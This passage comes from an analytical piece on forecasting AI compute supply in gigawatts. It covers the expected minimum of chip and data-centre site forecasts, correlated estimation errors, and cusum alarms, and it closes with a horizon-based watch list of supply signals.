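The smaller central forecast is 10 gigawatts, but expected supply is lower than that, because a surplus on one side can't make up for a shortfall on the other. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, give the exact formula:

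expected supply = C × Φ(−d) + S × Φ(d) − θ × φ(d)

C and S are the central forecasts for chips and sites. θ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two, √(2.4² + 2²) = 3.12 when the errors are independent, and d is (C − S) ÷ θ = 0.64. Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d, and φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. This gives

12 × 0.26 + 10 × 0.74 − 3.12 × 0.325 ≈ 9.5 gigawatts

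The probability that chips are the limit is 0.26. The forecaster can report expected supply of 9.5 gigawatts, with an 80% interval of 7.2 to 11.8 gigawatts. At 1.25 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, 9.5 gigawatts is about 12 million H100 equivalents.

The errors may not be independent, because a recession or a new tariff could delay both chips and buildings. If their correlation is 0.5, expected supply rises to 9.8 gigawatts and the chance that chips are the limit falls to 18%. Expected supply rises because shortfalls in chips and buildings tend to happen together, so less of either goes unused.

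The next table shows what happens if a packaging shortfall removes 2 gigawatts of chips, or if delays remove 2 gigawatts of powered space. The errors are independent again.

| Case | Chips | Powered space | Expected supply | Chance that chips are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 12 GW | 10 GW | 9.51 GW | 26% |
| Packaging shortfall | 10 GW | 10 GW | 8.75 GW | 50% |
| Site delay | 12 GW | 8 GW | 7.85 GW | 10% |
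| Both | 10 GW | 8 GW | 7.51 GW | 26% |

The site delay reduces supply by more than twice as much as the packaging shortfall, because many of the missing chips would have had no site to run in. The packaging shortfall still reduces supply, but an analyst who took the smaller central forecast would have seen no change from it.

### Errors that more sites don't remove

The forecast of powered space adds up estimates for many sites, so any error the sites share does not cancel out in the total.

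Epoch AI's 80% range for a site's IT power is a factor of 1.4 either way. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation for one site is

ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.26

or roughly 26%. For the average of n equal sites, the earlier formula for two estimates becomes approximately

0.26 × √((1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n)

| Sites | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
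| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between sites, going from 20 sites to 80 barely improves the forecast. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At this correlation, 20 sites are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of sites would be equivalent to more than two.

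Some shared error is likely because Epoch AI uses the same cooling model at many sites and assumes the same ratio of AI server power to total computing equipment power for every chip. If the model overestimates one type of chiller by 10%, every site with that chiller will look too big. The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has published the real figure. A forecaster could get a rough idea of it by checking whether the estimates for sites with known chip counts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

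In the invented example, an error of 0.19 on 10 gigawatts is 1.9 gigawatts. Treating the sites as independent would give an error of only 0.6 gigawatts. Using 0.6 instead of 2 would raise the bottom of the 80% interval from 7.2 gigawatts to 8.7, making the forecast look much safer than it is.

Even a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts may be too low, because the factor of 1.4 covers the size of sites but not their opening dates. If the share of the 12 listed gigawatts that opens on time could typically be off by 10 percentage points, that adds an error of 1.2 gigawatts. Combining this with the 1.9 gives a standard deviation of √(1.9² + 1.2²), or about 2.2. To reduce shared error, the forecaster needs a different kind of evidence, such as a utility's record of total data-centre load.

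### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who waits for bad news before deciding how to treat it can easily find a reason to ignore it. It is better to write down beforehand how the forecast will change in response, and by how much.

Suppose new packaging data imply chips for 9 gigawatts, with a standard deviation of 3.2, while the existing forecast is 12 gigawatts, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated, the weighting formula gives the new estimate a weight of 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + 3.2²), or 36%, and the chip forecast falls to 10.9 gigawatts. A Kalman filter adjusts a forecast in the same way each time a new figure arrives. Expected supply falls less, from 9.5 gigawatts to 9.3, because powered space is still the more likely limit.

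Some news should prompt a forecaster to look closer before revising the forecast. *Leading indicators of currency crises*, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, describes a system of this kind for currencies. It warns of a crisis within 24 months when an indicator crosses its threshold, which is set to balance false alarms against missed crises. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later test by Edison confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries, but it gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when crises would happen. A compute forecaster should expect similar problems.

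The false alarm rate also depends on how many series the forecaster watches. If errors are normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A forecaster watching ten monthly series would therefore get a false alarm about every three years. With a limit of two standard deviations, it would be roughly every two months.

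A strict limit on single months can miss a small but lasting decline. A cumulative-sum (cusum) alarm adds up the shortfalls instead:

new total = previous total + (forecast − actual) ÷ standard deviation − k

If the total falls below zero, the forecaster resets it to zero, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds h. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, a steady shortfall of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the total each month and triggers the alarm in the ninth month. A three-standard-deviation limit would take about 44 months on average to detect the same shortfall, though it would give fewer false alarms. SAS, a statistics software company, describes choosing h and k so that false alarms are rare but the alarm responds quickly to a real shift.

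Requiring a second source to agree cuts false alarms further. If each source gives a false alarm 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both do so at once only 0.25% of the time. But if each catches 80% of real changes, they both catch the same change only 64% of the time. A sensible compromise is to investigate when one source crosses its threshold and revise the forecast substantially when the second does too.

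### A watch list by horizon

The thresholds below are judgements, because no one has published enough scored forecasts to calculate them. The horizons allow for the time it takes to publish and confirm each signal. This delay puts the Korean memory signal in the last group, even though a chip's memory enters packaging about five months before the chip runs.

| Horizon | Signal | Threshold for concern | Likeliest false alarm | Second source |
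|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years | New memory and packaging factories | A large supplier delays one by six months or more | The supplier moves the capacity to another factory | Satellite images, sales of factory builders |
| Over two years | Texas projects in ERCOT's base-load group | Total falls more than 20% from 66 GW | ERCOT removes duplicates, or projects move | Network companies' spending plans |
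| One to two years | Taiwan's imports of chipmaking equipment | Below the year-earlier level for two quarters | A gap between factory projects | TSMC's spending plans |
| One to two years | Nvidia's purchase commitments for the next two fiscal years | Total for the same years falls 10% in a quarter | Memory gets cheaper | Memory makers' statements |
| One to two years | US data-centre construction starts | 25% below the previous peak for two quarters | A few very large sites start late | Free images of cleared land |
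| Three to twelve months | Nvidia's revenue forecast, per week | Below the current quarter, even after adding the usual beat | A change of chip generation | Packaging companies' monthly sales |
| Three to twelve months | Permits and grid connections | No approved power six months before opening | The owner brings in temporary generators | Utility filings, images of turbines |
| Three to twelve months | Roofs | None 150 days before opening, at sites with 10% of forecast space | The owner is converting an existing building | A sharp, recent image |
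| Under three months | Korean exports of multi-chip packages, in units | Two standard deviations below forecast for two months | The mix of products changes | Taiwan's memory imports from Korea |
| Under three months | Chillers | None one month before opening | The cooling equipment is indoors | Permits, thermal images |
| Under three months | Rental prices | Up 10% in a month | Demand jumps | Server makers' sales, site openings |

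By early December 2026, Project Jupiter had crossed the threshold for power, so a cautious forecaster would exclude most of its 1.7 to 2.7 gigawatts from the 2027 forecast of powered space.

US construction starts were halfway to an alarm after falling in the third quarter. To stay above the threshold, fourth-quarter starts must total at least 8.8 gigawatts, three-quarters of the second quarter's 11.7. October starts were 4.6 gigawatts, so November and December must add at least 4.2 between them.
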